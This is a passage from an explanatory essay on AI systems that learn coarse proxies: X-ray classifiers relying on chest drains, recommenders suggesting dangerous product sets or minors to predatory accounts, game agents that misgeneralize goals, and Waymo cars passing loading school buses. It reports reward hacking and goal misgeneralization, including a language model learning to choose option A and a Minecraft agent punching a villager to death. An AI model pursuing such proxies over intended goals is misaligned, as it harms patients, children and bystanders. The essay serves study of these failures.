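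A different test of one of those models found a much smaller effect. Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026), in *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, kept the network fixed and trained probes for pneumothorax at 17 points inside it. The final probe had an AUC of 0.840 with drains and 0.812 without. The probes' confidence on images with and without drains began to diverge only in the last few of the network's 16 blocks, which fits earlier experiments where networks detected small, localised cues late. The size of the gap is uncertain because software supplied the drain labels for patients without a pneumothorax. The researchers examined five of these images by eye and found drains in three that were labelled as having none.

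The best result comes from a commercial system trained on 124 separate findings, including drains. In *Do comprehensive deep learning algorithms suffer from hidden stratification?*, Seah, Tang and colleagues (2021) measured an AUC of 0.981 for ordinary pneumothorax overall and 0.986 in patients without a drain. They suggest that the detailed labels protected it, because its largest drop, to 0.968, was in patients who were not upright, the only subgroup they tested that had no label of its own in training. A pneumothorax is also harder to see in those patients, so this is weak evidence. Nobody trained the same network without the extra labels for comparison. Most of the researchers worked for the vendor, although Oakden-Rayner was also an author, and the test images came from the same population as the training images. Still, the result shows that a detector can do well on untreated patients,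 so the weakness is not inherent in reading X-rays by machine.

### Repairing the proxy

Kina and Petersen (2026), in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, deliberately made the fault worse to study it. In their training data, 75% of patients with a pneumothorax had a drain, and 75% of patients without a pneumothorax had no drain. They then tested a DenseNet on images that reversed the link, so that drains appeared only in images without a pneumothorax, and the AUC was 0.23. A score this far below 0.5 means the model was ranking the images backwards, by their drains. If the untreated cases had merely been hard to see, the AUC would have dropped towards 0.5.

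Their repair leaves the network alone and corrects its scores. If the two kinds of patient are equally numerous in the training data, 75% of images with a drain show the disease and 25% of images without one do. A model that learns these rates starts from odds of 3 to 1 in favour of disease when it detects a drain, and 1 to 3 when it does not. The correction divides out those starting odds:

corrected odds = model's odds ÷ odds of disease in that drain group

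Suppose an image with a drain scores 0.6 and an image without one scores 0.4, which correspond to odds of 1.5 and 0.67. Dividing the first odds by 3 and the second by one third gives 0.5 and 2, or probabilities of 0.33 and 0.67, so the patient without a drain now ranks first. In practice, Kina and Petersen fitted the correction for each group on separate validation images.

With the correction, the DenseNet's AUC on the reversed images rose from 0.23 to 0.73. The correction does not reorder images within either drain group, so the evidence of disease must already have been affecting the score, but the drain had outweighed it. On images that followed the usual link, the AUC fell from near perfect to 0.73 because the drain no longer helped.

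Two frozen foundation models depended less on drains to begin with, and the same correction also helped them. On the reversed images, MedSigLIP rose from 0.57 to 0.87 and MedImageInsight from 0.64 to 0.89, but both again did worse on the images that followed the link. The test set had only 100 images, so these figures are rough.

The method requires information about whether each new patient has a drain. This adds little burden in triage, because the system needs the same information to put untreated patients first. Some other methods try to remove all information about the drain from the representation. This might stop the model from using the drain as a proxy for a collapsed lung, but a triage system built on such a representation could no longer distinguish treated patients from untreated ones.

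Clinicians can also specify the fix themselves. Zhao, Cornejo Merodio and colleagues (2026), in *From Clinical Intent to Clinical Model*, built a system in which clinicians describe what they want and an AI coding agent develops the model. For pneumothorax, the clinicians' knowledge of the drain problem helped cut the partial correlation between drains and the model's output from 0.53 to 0.07. The AUC on images without drains improved in every patient group tested.

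The finished model detects 68% of pneumothoraces in patients without a drain and 55% in patients with one, so it now does worse on treated patients. In instructions for the model's users, the agent recommended it for emergency triage and for checks before a doctor has inserted a drain, and warned that nobody has validated it for patients who already have one.

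## Shop recommendations: from books to every kind of product

The X-ray models got their coarse category from labels that software had extracted from doctors' reports, but a shop's recommendation system can form one without any labels. Online shops often suggest products that earlier customers bought together, and those customers may have had very different reasons for buying them. The reasons hardly matter while a shop sells mostly books, but they matter much more once it also sells dangerous goods.

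### Item-to-item collaborative filtering

Amazon began as a bookshop, and in 2003 its engineers published the method behind its suggestions. Linden, Smith and York, in *Amazon.com Recommendations*, call it item-to-item collaborative filtering. Collaborative filtering means predicting what one customer will want from what other customers have done. Earlier versions searched for customers similar to the one visiting the site, which was too slow for a shop with more than 29 million customers and several million products. Amazon searched for similar products instead, and did most of the work in advance:

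1. For each product, the program finds everyone who bought it and lists everything else those people bought.
2. It computes a similarity score between the product and each item on that list, and stores the scores in a table.
3. When a customer visits, the program looks up the products most similar to those the customer has already bought or rated, combines the results and recommends the most popular or most closely correlated ones.

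A product's representation is a vector, which is a list of numbers with one entry for each customer. In the simplest version, the entry is 1 if the customer bought the product and 0 otherwise. The similarity of two products is the cosine of the angle between their vectors, which for ones and zeros comes to:

cos(A, B) = (customers who bought both) / √(buyers of A × buyers of B)

The cosine is 0 if the products have no buyers in common and 1 if they have exactly the same buyers. Take a shop with four products and six customers:

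| | Ana | Ben | Cleo | Dev | Eve | Finn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headlamp | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Batteries | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Rival headlamp | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Trail map | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The headlamp and the batteries have four buyers each and two in common, so their cosine is 2/√(4 × 4), or 0.5. The headlamp and the trail map have the same counts, so their cosine is also 0.5. The rival headlamp has one buyer, who also bought the first headlamp, so the cosine for the two headlamps is 1/√(4 × 1), or 0.5.

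All three products are equally "similar" to the headlamp, but for different reasons. The batteries power it, the rival could replace it, and the map is for the same hobby. The table contains only who bought what, so no calculation on it can recover those reasons. In the terms used for the warehouse robot, the distinction is absent from the input.

### What "bought together" merges

Osowska-Kurczab, Nazarko and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Co-purchase Relation*, measured this mixture at Allegro, a Polish online marketplace with more than 20 million active buyers a month. Annotators labelled 400 pairs of products that customers had bought within a short time of each other, and at least two annotators had to agree on each label. Before filtering, 36% of the pairs were complements (products that work together), 16% were substitutes (products that could replace each other), and 48% were unrelated.

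Keeping only pairs that customers frequently buy together removes many coincidences, but it doesn't separate substitutes from complements. People who buy one flavour of dog food, for example, often buy another. In the Allegro test, a strict minimum number of joint purchases cut the share of unrelated pairs from 44% to 22%. The share of substitutes rose from 28% to 43%, and the share of complements only from 29% to 36%.

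None of the three labels is specific to products that someone combines to cause harm. These would usually count as complements because they work together, as a camera and its lens do. A system that gets better at finding complements may therefore also get better at completing dangerous sets.

A bad book suggestion wastes a little space on the page, and the reader ignores it. Merging therefore does little harm for any pair in a catalogue of books. Once the catalogue includes hazardous goods, the harm is enormous for a few pairs, but these are so rare that the average barely changes. The shop's usual measures of success may even improve when it recommends a dangerous combination. Linden and colleagues judge recommendations by how often people click on them and buy, so a customer who buys every part of a dangerous set counts as a success.

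The cosine also gives small groups of buyers a lot of influence over specialist products. If ten people buy one such product, ten buy another, and four of them buy both, the cosine is 0.4. Two bestsellers with 10,000 buyers each and 400 in common have a cosine of only 0.04. A few people with a shared purpose can therefore determine what the shop suggests to everyone who looks at a specialist product, unless the shop requires a minimum number of buyers.

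### The explosives report of 2017

In September 2017, days after an apparently home-made bomb went off on the London Underground, Britain's Channel 4 News reported that Amazon was suggesting products that could together make an explosive. The suggestions came from the features "Frequently bought together" and "Customers who bought this also bought", according to Fortune's *Amazon Reviewing Its Site After Being Found to Suggest Bomb-Making Ingredients* (2017). Amazon said two days later that it was reviewing its website. The company also said that it sold only products that complied with UK law and would continue to work closely with the police, according to the Los Angeles Times (2017).

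A lawyer can check products for compliance one at a time. But every item in a dangerous set may be lawful to sell, and then the problem is offering them together.

People who bought the same goods for a lawful hobby would leave the same pattern in the sales records as bomb-makers, so the finding doesn't show that any earlier customer had built a bomb. The resulting suggestions would be just as useful to someone who wanted to build one. The finding also doesn't show exactly how Amazon computed the suggestions. Its software may have changed a great deal since 2003, although the names of both features refer to products bought together.

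### The lawsuits over suicides

The most detailed public allegations about Amazon's suggestions come from two lawsuits in Washington State. Four people aged 17 to 27 died by suicide in 2020 and 2021, and their families sued Amazon over a product that each of the four had bought on its site. Justice Whitener (2026) set out the families' allegations in *Scott v. Amazon.com, Inc*. The Washington Supreme Court had to presume the allegations true because the cases had not reached trial.

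The families allege that the product has no legitimate household use in the form sold. They say Amazon had known since 2018 that people were using it for suicide and kept selling it without checking buyers' ages. They also allege that "Frequently bought together" and "Customers who viewed this item also viewed" showed people looking at the product other items that would help them use it for suicide. They say Amazon then emailed reminders advertising these products to people who had viewed it.

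If the allegations are true, the system may have learned the association from people in crisis. According to the complaints, outside sources were directing people at risk to Amazon's product pages. Each visitor who then looked at the other items would have strengthened the link between the products and made the shop more likely to show those items to the next visitor.

Amazon's defence concerns the sale as much as the suggestions. It argued that:

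- a seller has no duty to protect buyers from a danger that is obvious or known;
- courts have long refused to make sellers liable for the misuse of a product that has no defect, even if the misuse is foreseeable;
- there is no principled way to decide how much misuse should oblige a shop to stop selling something, so a retailer could face liability after hearing of a single case.

Amazon also argued that it did not know these buyers were likely to use the product for suicide. EPIC, a privacy organisation that filed a brief against Amazon's position, replied that collecting so much data about its customers gives a company unusual insight into how they will use what they buy. The suggestions came from purchase data, which does not record why people buy a product. But the families say that parents had written to Amazon, that reviews had described the deaths, and that Amazon already controlled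 sales of the product in countries where the law required it. If so, Amazon had the information it needed to treat this product differently, though not in the purchase data.

The trial court refused to dismiss the claims. The Court of Appeals reversed in 2024, holding that a seller's conduct is not the legal cause of a death by suicide. On 19 February 2026, the Supreme Court restored the claims. It held that suicide does not automatically bar them and that a jury must decide whether the deaths were a foreseeable result of selling the product. Amazon can still argue misuse at trial.

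In a concurrence, Justice González focused on the recommendations. He compared them to putting the same goods next to each other on a shop shelf, and argued that if the families prove their case, a jury could find Amazon's conduct reckless or intentional rather than merely negligent. The court did not decide whether the recommendations contributed to any of the deaths. That will be hard to prove for a buyer who came to the site already knowing what to look for.

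The litigation remains unresolved, and no later decision in the Washington cases had been found by early December 2026. The families' law firm, C.A. Goldberg, says it has brought ten lawsuits against Amazon since February 2022 for the families of 28 people who died. Courts in other states may treat sellers differently. On 3 December, Fisher (2026) reported in Legal Newsline that Alabama's Supreme Court had barred lawsuits over similar deaths against another company that once sold the product. That ruling does not bind Washington courts.

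### When the recommended items are people

Social networks suggest people to each other much as shops suggest products. Meta's Instagram, for example, has a feature called "Accounts You May Follow". The category "someone this user may want to follow" is broad enough to include a classmate, a cousin and a favourite singer, and for an adult who preys on children, it also includes children.

In May 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission presented an internal Meta document from 2019 in court. Griffin and Wagner (2025), in *Instagram Suggested ‘Groomers’ Connect With Minors, FTC Says*, report that it compared the suggestions shown to all adults with those shown to "groomers", Meta's term for accounts it had identified as behaving in a predatory way towards children. Further figures come from a court filing that After Babel's *Meta’s Child Sex-Trafficking Problem* describes:

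| Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|
| 7% | Share of follow suggestions shown to all adults that were minors |
| 27% | The same share for accounts identified as groomers |
| 2 million | Minors' accounts suggested to groomers over three months |
| 22% | Share of those suggestions that led to a follow request |
| 1.4 million | Accounts that may have interacted inappropriately with children, suggested to teenagers in a single day |

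The last figure is from an internal audit in 2022. Bloomberg Law's *Instagram Suggested ‘Groomers’ Connect With Minors, FTC Says* (2025) dates the 2 million figure to 2019, while After Babel, quoting the filing, dates it to 2023. All five figures count suggestions or follow requests, so they don't show how many children were harmed.

Minors thus made up nearly four times the usual share of recommendations to accounts that Meta considered predatory. The system did not need a concept of predation to produce this result. It may have suggested accounts similar to those a person already follows, which would show more children to an adult who follows many of them. The figures alone do not prove this explanation. As with the collapsed lungs, anyone who saw only the 7% average would have missed the subgroup that matters.

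A shop can judge a product suggestion by its value to the customer, because the product has no interests of its own. When a system suggests people, the suggestion can harm the person suggested. Counting follow requests as successes ignores that person's interests, so a predatory adult's request to a child counts as much as a request between friends.

Meta could identify groomers well enough to count them. If it could also identify them when it generated the suggestions, it had a distinction it didn't use, and a simple rule could have kept minors out of those adults' lists. According to After Babel, Meta's own researchers recommended in 2019 that teenagers' accounts be private by default, a broader remedy that would not have depended on detecting predators.

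Fortune (2024) reports that internal messages and presentations from 2020 and 2021, made public through a lawsuit by New Mexico, show that Meta knew of the dangers of suggesting connections between adults and children, and that Instagram began restricting adults' ability to message minors in 2021.

### Separating substitutes from complements

Shops have a commercial reason to split "related products" into finer categories. Someone choosing a phone may want to see other phones, while someone who has just bought one is more likely to want a case. *Inferring Networks of Substitutable and Complementary Products* (McAuley, Pandey and Leskovec, 2015) presents a system called Sceptre that predicts substitutes, such as another phone, separately from complements, such as a case.

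Sceptre describes each product by the share of its review text that each topic takes up. To compare two products, it multiplies their shares topic by topic. It then uses one set of weights to turn the results into a "substitute" score and another to turn them into a "complement" score. It learns the topics and both sets of weights together.

Suppose that reviews of both headlamps are 70% about lighting and 30% about hiking, and that reviews of the trail map are entirely about hiking. The two headlamps get 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 for lighting and 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 for hiking. The headlamp and the map get 0 and 0.3. With these invented weights, a positive score means that the relation holds:

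substitute score = 10 × lighting − 2

complement score = 20 × hiking − 10 × lighting − 2

| | Substitute score | Complement score |
|---|---|---|
| Headlamp and rival headlamp | 2.9 | −5.1 |
| Headlamp and trail map | −2.0 | 4.0 |

The cosine gave both pairs 0.5, but the new scores separate them because reviews contain information that the purchase table lacked. Sceptre also uses the difference between the two products' topics to predict the direction of each relation. Direction matters because a laptop buyer may need a spare battery, but a battery buyer rarely needs a laptop.

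McAuley and colleagues trained and tested the system on Amazon data covering 9 million products and 237 million links between them. To teach it to tell substitutes from complements, they used known examples of each as counterexamples for the other. It classified 86% to 97% of test pairs correctly, depending on the product type and the relation, and did better on substitutes than on complements.

Nobody labelled the pairs by hand, so those scores measure agreement with customers' behaviour. The researchers counted two products as substitutes if people who viewed one also viewed the other, and as complements if people who bought one also bought the other. In the Washington lawsuits, the families say that "Customers who viewed this item also viewed" led to products for use together with the first one, which the researchers' rule would wrongly count as substitutes.

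Later work also separates complements from substitutes, but uses different evidence. Tian, Lautz and colleagues (2021), in *Extracting Complements and Substitutes from Sales Data*, infer both relations from shop transactions by testing which patterns differ significantly from chance. *Suggest, Complement, Inspire* (2025) describes the separate models that Allegro deployed for similar, complementary and inspirational products. Mixing these relations is still common enough that TREC, a long-running series of shared tests for search systems, made separating them a task. According to *Overview of the TREC 2025 Product Search and Recommendation Track* (2026), a typical row of "related products" mixes several relations, and participants are asked to tell complements from substitutes.

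### Why hazard needs a label of its own

None of these systems distinguishes dangerous complements from harmless ones. If customers buy two products together and the products work together, the pair counts as correct, regardless of how people use it. Sceptre could in principle learn hazard as a third relation, since its method works for any type of link, but someone would first have to supply examples of hazardous pairs, which purchase data does not provide.

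People could add such knowledge to Allegro's newer system through its list of which product categories go with which. The system uses this list before the model searches for complements. Osowska-Kurczab and colleagues build the list from annotators' judgements, experts' rules and purchase statistics, in that order of priority. The shop can change the list without retraining the model, so an expert who spotted a dangerous combination of categories could remove it the same day.

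But a rule about categories is also coarse. It would block harmless pairs of products along with the dangerous one, and it could not stop a dangerous pair within a combination of categories that the shop wants to keep. Allegro also fills the same row of suggestions from other sources, including collaborative filtering and bestseller lists, so a pair removed from the category list could return through one of those. A hazard filter therefore has to act on the final list of suggestions from all sources.

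The safest and simplest rule may be for a shop to mark products that regulators restrict or that have been involved in deaths, and then neither recommend them nor show recommendations beside them. The shop doesn't have to work out which buyers are in danger, because the rule is acceptable for all of them, just as the robot doesn't have to identify obstacles if it steers around every one. Laboratories lose a few convenient suggestions, but the shop no longer suggests further products to a person in crisis. The rule doesn't settle whether the shop should sell these products to the public at all, which is the larger issue in the Washington cases.

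Staff can check for existing problems without special tools because they can read a table of similar products directly. If a shop marks 500 products and shows 20 suggestions beside each, staff have 10,000 entries to read. Channel 4, working from outside the company, found its examples on ordinary product pages. Staff who check only pairs will miss sets of three products that are dangerous only in combination, so they also have to consider everything on the page together with what might already be in the customer's basket.

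## Game agents that learned a place instead of a goal

A shop's recommendation system only makes suggestions, and the customer decides whether to follow them. Other AI systems choose actions themselves, so a system that has confused two goals can pursue the wrong one. Researchers have studied this mostly in simple video games, where they can move the goal and see what the system does.

Designers train game-playing programs, called agents, by reinforcement learning. At each step, an agent receives an observation, such as a picture of the screen, and chooses an action, such as moving right. The game sometimes returns a reward for an outcome the designers want. A neural network turns observations into actions, and training adjusts it so that actions that led to more reward become more likely. The designers never tell the agent the goal and only score its results.

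### A coin that always stood at the end

CoinRun is a platform game in which a program generates a new layout for every level. The agent starts on the left and has to get past monsters and other obstacles to reach a single coin at the far right. According to OpenAI's *Quantifying generalization in reinforcement learning*, collecting the coin is the only way to earn a reward, and hitting an obstacle ends the level.

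Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021), in *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on 100,000 of these levels for 200 million steps, then tested it on levels with the coin in a random place. The agent still dodged the monsters and cleared the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin. It sometimes ran into the coin by accident, but often missed it and carried on to the end of the level. Recordings published as *coinrun videos* show another agent behaving the same way, reaching the end and earning nothing before the time runs out.

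This failure can be hard to see in a simple success rate. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, retrained the agent and tested it on 50,000 levels with moved coins. It collected the coin in 59.13% of them, but a script that only moved right, with random jumps, collected it in 55.50%, because the coin was often in its path. The trained agent's small advantage may come entirely from avoiding monsters and pits. In one level, the agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it.

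Koch and colleagues trained more agents with the coin placed at random in 2%, 3%, 6% or 11% of levels. The more levels had a randomly placed coin, the less often the agents ran past it to the end, and random placement in just 2% of levels removed most of these failures. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication in which the coin could appear anywhere in the last fifth of each training level. That agent collected coins anywhere in a level, including places where none had appeared in training.

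### Why the reward could not separate the goals

The end of the level was a proxy for the coin. Two agents, one that seeks the coin and one that runs to the end, would earn these rewards:

| | Coin at the end | Coin elsewhere, off the agent's path |
|---|---|---|
| Seeks the coin | 1 | 1 |
| Runs to the end | 1 | 0 |

The coin was at the right-hand end of every training level, so more levels of the same kind would not have helped the agent distinguish getting the coin from moving right. Which goal an agent learns then depends on its inductive bias, the tendency of a network and its training procedure to settle on some solutions rather than others. Koch and colleagues suspect that the agent learned to move right because that is such a simple rule for action. They expect an agent to be more likely to learn a proxy if it is simpler than the real goal, easier to predict or rewarded more often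 along the way.

The proxy can also be an object. In another of their games, the agent collected keys and used them to open chests, and only opening a chest earned a reward. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth collecting. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys, though half of them were useless. It had put keys it needed and keys it didn't in the same category, which was harmless as long as keys were scarce.

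Koch and colleagues first called this an objective robustness failure, and later adopted Rohin Shah's term, goal misgeneralization. The agent's skills carry over to new circumstances, but it uses them to pursue the wrong goal. They consider this more dangerous than a loss of skill, because a competent agent can bring about much worse outcomes than the accidents an incompetent one might cause. Goal misgeneralization also differs from exploiting a badly written reward, where an agent gets a high score for doing the wrong thing. In CoinRun, the reward was correct and the agent scored poorly on it.

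Under this definition, an agent has a goal if attributing that goal to it helps predict its behaviour, whether or not anything inside the network represents the goal.

### What the CoinRun network represented

The CoinRun network has two outputs: an actor that chooses the next move and a critic that estimates the reward still to come. Training uses the critic's estimates to judge the actor's choices. Koch and colleagues compared these estimates on 950 images, some with a coin and some without. The estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference.

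They then let the agent pass through the end wall. The critic had learned to value the place just in front of the wall. Its estimate peaked there, so an agent guided by it would have stopped. The actor had learned to move right, and it went through the wall all 114 times it got there.

In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tested whether the CoinRun agent's network represented the coin. They trained a supervisor program that decided at every step whether to let the agent act or hand control to an expert agent. A version that received the game screen called the expert in 11.4% of steps when the coin was present and never when it was absent. A version that received only the representation from the CoinRun agent's second-to-last layer called the expert less often when the coin was present (6.1%) than when it was absent (13.4%),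 and its calls tended to come near ledges. This suggests that the representation did not contain information about the coin.

The evidence is indirect because the researchers did not train a probe to detect the coin, and an earlier layer might still have kept information about it. Koch and colleagues also found that the coin occasionally appeared in maps of the pixels that most affected the critic.

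If the coin is missing from the representation, a safeguard based on the agent's uncertainty will react too late. Trinh and colleagues built one that called the expert whenever the agent was unsure of its next move. Most calls came after the agent had passed the coin and reached the right-hand wall. The agent did better with this help than without it, but better still when the calls came at random moments.

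### A maze network that tracked the cheese

Koch and colleagues also trained agents to find cheese in a maze, again with the cheese in or near one corner. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), Mini, Grietzer and colleagues examined one of these networks, which has 3.5 million parameters. In that network's training, the cheese was always in the five-by-five block of squares at the top right.

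They tested the agent in about 5,000 mazes where the cheese was outside that block and the routes to the cheese and the corner split. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of them. Three distances, including the number of steps from the split to the cheese, predicted whether it would succeed with 82.4% accuracy. The agent was more likely to go to the cheese when it was closer in a straight line, even when the walking distance was the same.

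The network has 128 channels about halfway through, each a 16-by-16 grid of numbers. The researchers found 11 in which the high values moved with the cheese. To test whether the network used these channels, they replaced the values in them with values recorded in a different maze, then checked whether the agent's most likely move at the fork changed. Over 200 mazes, the move changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore influence the route mainly through the position of the cheese, though they also carry other information.

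The effect was much weaker away from the forks. Swapping in values from a random maze changed the agent's move probabilities by an average of 1.26% across every open square in 30 mazes, compared with 0.54% for the same swap in 11 randomly chosen channels.

Mini and colleagues could also often steer the agent towards a part of the maze by raising the matching number in a single channel, one of 32,768 numbers at that stage of the network. To measure this, they removed the cheese, aimed the agent at each square in turn, and took the geometric mean of the probabilities it gave to the correct steps. In 13-by-13 mazes, the average was 0.647 when they changed one channel and 0.695 when they changed all 11. Putting real cheese on the target square worked better, so the network must also track the cheese in ways they had not found.

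The researchers recorded how adding cheese to a maze changed the network's activations, then subtracted that difference while the agent was running. The agent often behaved as if the cheese were not there. Adding the difference instead did not make the agent seek the cheese more, so strengthening that signal would not have fixed its behavior.

Both agents run past the object they were trained to reach, but the networks differ. The CoinRun network probably did not represent the coin. The maze network did represent the cheese and use that information, but its tendency to head for the corner was sometimes stronger. The training levels may explain the difference. An agent could finish every CoinRun level without looking for the coin, but the maze agent had to find the cheese within the corner block where it was placed. Similar networks trained with the cheese confined to a one-by-one or two-by-two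 block did not pursue it outside the corner region at all.

It is hard to predict how much variety is enough. The five-by-five block covers a fifth of the width of the largest mazes. The same fraction was enough in CoinRun, but the maze agent still failed to reach the cheese in more than a quarter of the test mazes.

### Contrived levels and small networks

These networks are tiny by current standards, and the researchers designed the training levels so that the two goals coincided. A person who had seen only those levels might not have guessed the intended goal either. It is therefore reasonable to doubt that the results apply to large models with varied training.

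Agents can learn the wrong goal even when some training levels distinguish it from the intended one. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) varied the share of such levels. In a maze with cheese usually in the corner, ordinary training kept producing agents that went to the corner until the cheese was elsewhere in about 10% of levels. In a similar game with the cheese usually on a dish, 1% was enough to correct the error. As with the warehouse robot that pushed people aside, rare failures may reduce average reward too little for training to correct them.

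*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves that if training is ambiguous between two goals, many training methods may produce an agent that pursues the wrong one in new situations. The proof does not show how often this will happen.

Evidence from larger models is more limited. *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) describes the nearest equivalent of CoinRun, an experiment in which language models were trained on multiple-choice questions whose correct answer was always option A. The models learned to choose option A rather than the correct answer. Further training without the bias reversed this, but unevenly. The models' size and broad earlier training did not prevent the problem, although the researchers had created the bias on purpose.

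In another case, an agent learned a proxy that nobody had planted. *Interpretability in Action* (Jucys, Adamopoulos and colleagues, 2024) studied a large agent that plays Minecraft, a game in which players punch trees to collect wood. When a villager in brown clothes stood still under green leaves, the agent mistook him for a tree trunk and punched him to death.

Language models can also carry over a habit that a task does not call for. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes an earlier test in which the language model Gopher evaluated mathematical expressions and could ask for missing values. It asked questions even when no values were missing. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the language model GPT-OSS-20B had to move through a grid to a goal square. In grids with a key but no door, it picked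 up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. It still reached the goal in 98.9% of runs, so the habit did little harm. The instructions explained what a key was, which may have suggested to the model that the key mattered.

Large models usually go through several stages of training, and a later stage may not remove a goal learned earlier. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 96 agents, all small networks, to seek one coloured shape in a maze and then another. The agents kept preferring features of the first object even when the second did not share them. When the two objects shared a feature, such as colour, the agents learned less about the second object's new features.

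Brown and Young's agents tended to follow shape more than colour. An agent that Koch and colleagues trained to seek a yellow gem followed colour instead, choosing a yellow star over a red gem. A developer therefore can't rely on a general rule about which feature an agent will follow.

### Training on the cases that separate the goals

Moving the coin in some training levels is cheap, but someone first has to realise that the coin and the end of the level might come apart. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested methods that look for such levels automatically, using a quantity called regret:

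regret = best reward attainable in a level − reward the agent gets

An agent that always goes to the corner has no regret when the cheese is there and high regret when it is elsewhere. If the cheese is worth a reward of 1 and is elsewhere in 1% of levels, the agent's average regret is at most 0.01. A second program selects high-regret levels for further training, so the agent trains on the rare levels much more often. The researchers proved that if training keeps the agent's regret below some small number on the worst possible mix of levels, its regret will be below that number on every other mix.

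In the corner maze, all the regret-based methods worked when the cheese was elsewhere in 1% of levels, while ordinary training needed about 10%. The strongest method worked in all three test games even when the goals required different behavior in only 1 level in 100,000. But it required the exact value of the best attainable reward, which can rarely be known outside small games. With an estimate of that value, the same method did worse than ordinary training on the game with keys and chests. The regret-based methods also need a correct reward in the rare levels, and they can't select a level that never occurs unless the program can create it.

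Armstrong and colleagues tried to correct the agent's goal without using any reward from the new levels. Their agent explored 50 levels where the coin had been moved, and their program proposed that the original reward had been for either reaching the end or getting the coin. A person only had to choose between the two. After more training on the chosen goal, the agent collected the coin in 71.70% of levels, up from 59.13%. When nobody chose and the agent pursued both goals, it collected the coin in 65.42%. The method is proprietary, and the company that owns it tested it on only this game.

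Developers of language-model agents sometimes use process reward models, which grade each intermediate step instead of only the final answer. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) notes that most of the evidence for these models comes from mathematical reasoning, and does not show that they can detect an agent pursuing the wrong goal over a long task. For example, a grader that checked each of the CoinRun agent's jumps for skill would have approved nearly all of them, even as the agent ran past the coin.

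## Waymo: school buses and freeway work zones

Waymo, which is owned by Google's parent Alphabet, runs driverless taxis in 15 US metropolitan areas. The worst mistake a game agent could make was to run past a coin, but a similar mistake by one of these taxis can endanger children or road workers. Between December 2025 and November 2026, Waymo issued recalls over school buses, flooded roads, freeway work zones and police officers directing traffic. Waymo owns the cars, so a recall meant changing their software or restricting where they could drive.

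Coarse categories seem to have caused some of these faults. But outsiders cannot examine Waymo's networks, so the evidence comes mostly from Waymo's own short filings and from investigators' accounts of single incidents.

### Stopping for a school bus, then driving on

When an American school bus stops to let children on or off, it flashes red lights and swings out an arm with a stop sign on it. Texas drivers, for example, must stop and wait until the signals end. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus, then drove on before the bus had retracted its arm. Waymo later identified this as the first known case of a software fault. It explained the fault that December in a filing with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, which published it as *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025).

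The software had a rule against holding up "priority vehicles", a class that included public buses and school buses. The fault unfolded like this:

1. The car stopped, or began to stop, for a school bus that was showing its signals.
2. The software predicted what the vehicles around it were about to do.
3. From these predictions, it calculated that the car might be blocking the school bus or another priority vehicle.
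4. The car drove on to clear the way, although the bus was still showing its signals.

The rule makes sense for a city bus stuck behind a taxi or a school bus driving to its next stop. It is wrong for a school bus that is loading, because the bus is meant to stay stopped and children may be crossing in front of the car.

Waymo's cars had followed the rule without this problem until the software release of 20 August 2025, which Waymo rolled out widely in mid-September. That release changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. With the new predictions, cars that had stopped for a school bus sometimes calculated that they were in its way.

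A made-up example shows how a better prediction method could have this effect. Suppose a car moves off whenever the software puts the chance that it is blocking a priority vehicle above 0.5, and the software gives these estimates:

| | Truly blocked? | Old method | New method |
|---|---|---|---|
| City bus waiting to get past | Yes | 0.45 | 0.90 |
| School bus loading children | No | 0.20 | 0.60 |

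If nine in ten of these encounters are with city buses, the new method reduces the average error from about 0.52 to 0.15. It also keeps the car from holding up city buses. Testers would approve the prediction method if they tested it alone, and the rule if they tested it with the old predictions, but the two together send the car past a loading school bus.

The warehouse robot became dangerous when the firm gave it an arm. Waymo's cars had no new powers and drove the same kinds of street as before, but their rule about priority vehicles was receiving different inputs because a different component now supplied them. A developer who rechecks categories only when a system gets new roles or powers would therefore have missed this fault.

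### The December recall

Waymo's engineers found the cause in October 2025 while investigating a rise in the number of cars passing school buses. On 30 October, a Waymo safety committee decided to change the software without waiting for the next regular release, and the company updated all the affected cars between 5 and 17 November. With the new software, a car no longer prioritizes clearing the way for other vehicles over staying stopped for a school bus that is showing its signals.

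The recall covered 3,067 vehicles. Waymo knew of 12 citations connected with the fault, all between 25 September and 14 November, but no collisions. It also said the sensors and software for detecting and avoiding people kept working while its cars passed the buses.

The fault was rare per mile driven. According to NHTSA, Waymo's system drove about two million miles a week in 2025, so 12 citations in seven weeks is roughly one per 1.2 million miles. Police do not see every violation, so the true rate was probably higher, but even a much higher rate would hardly affect a score averaged over all driving.

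It is less clear that a coarse category was to blame. The cars initially stopped for the buses, so some part of the software distinguished a loading school bus from ordinary traffic. Waymo says its fix concerns the order of two rules, which suggests that the car used this distinction but the rule about blocking outweighed it. That rule may still have used too coarse a category, if it applied the same test to a loading school bus as to a city bus. But sometimes the car may have seemed to be blocking a different vehicle, such as a city bus behind it. The software could then have classified every vehicle correctly and still followed the wrong rule.

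### School bus incidents after the fix

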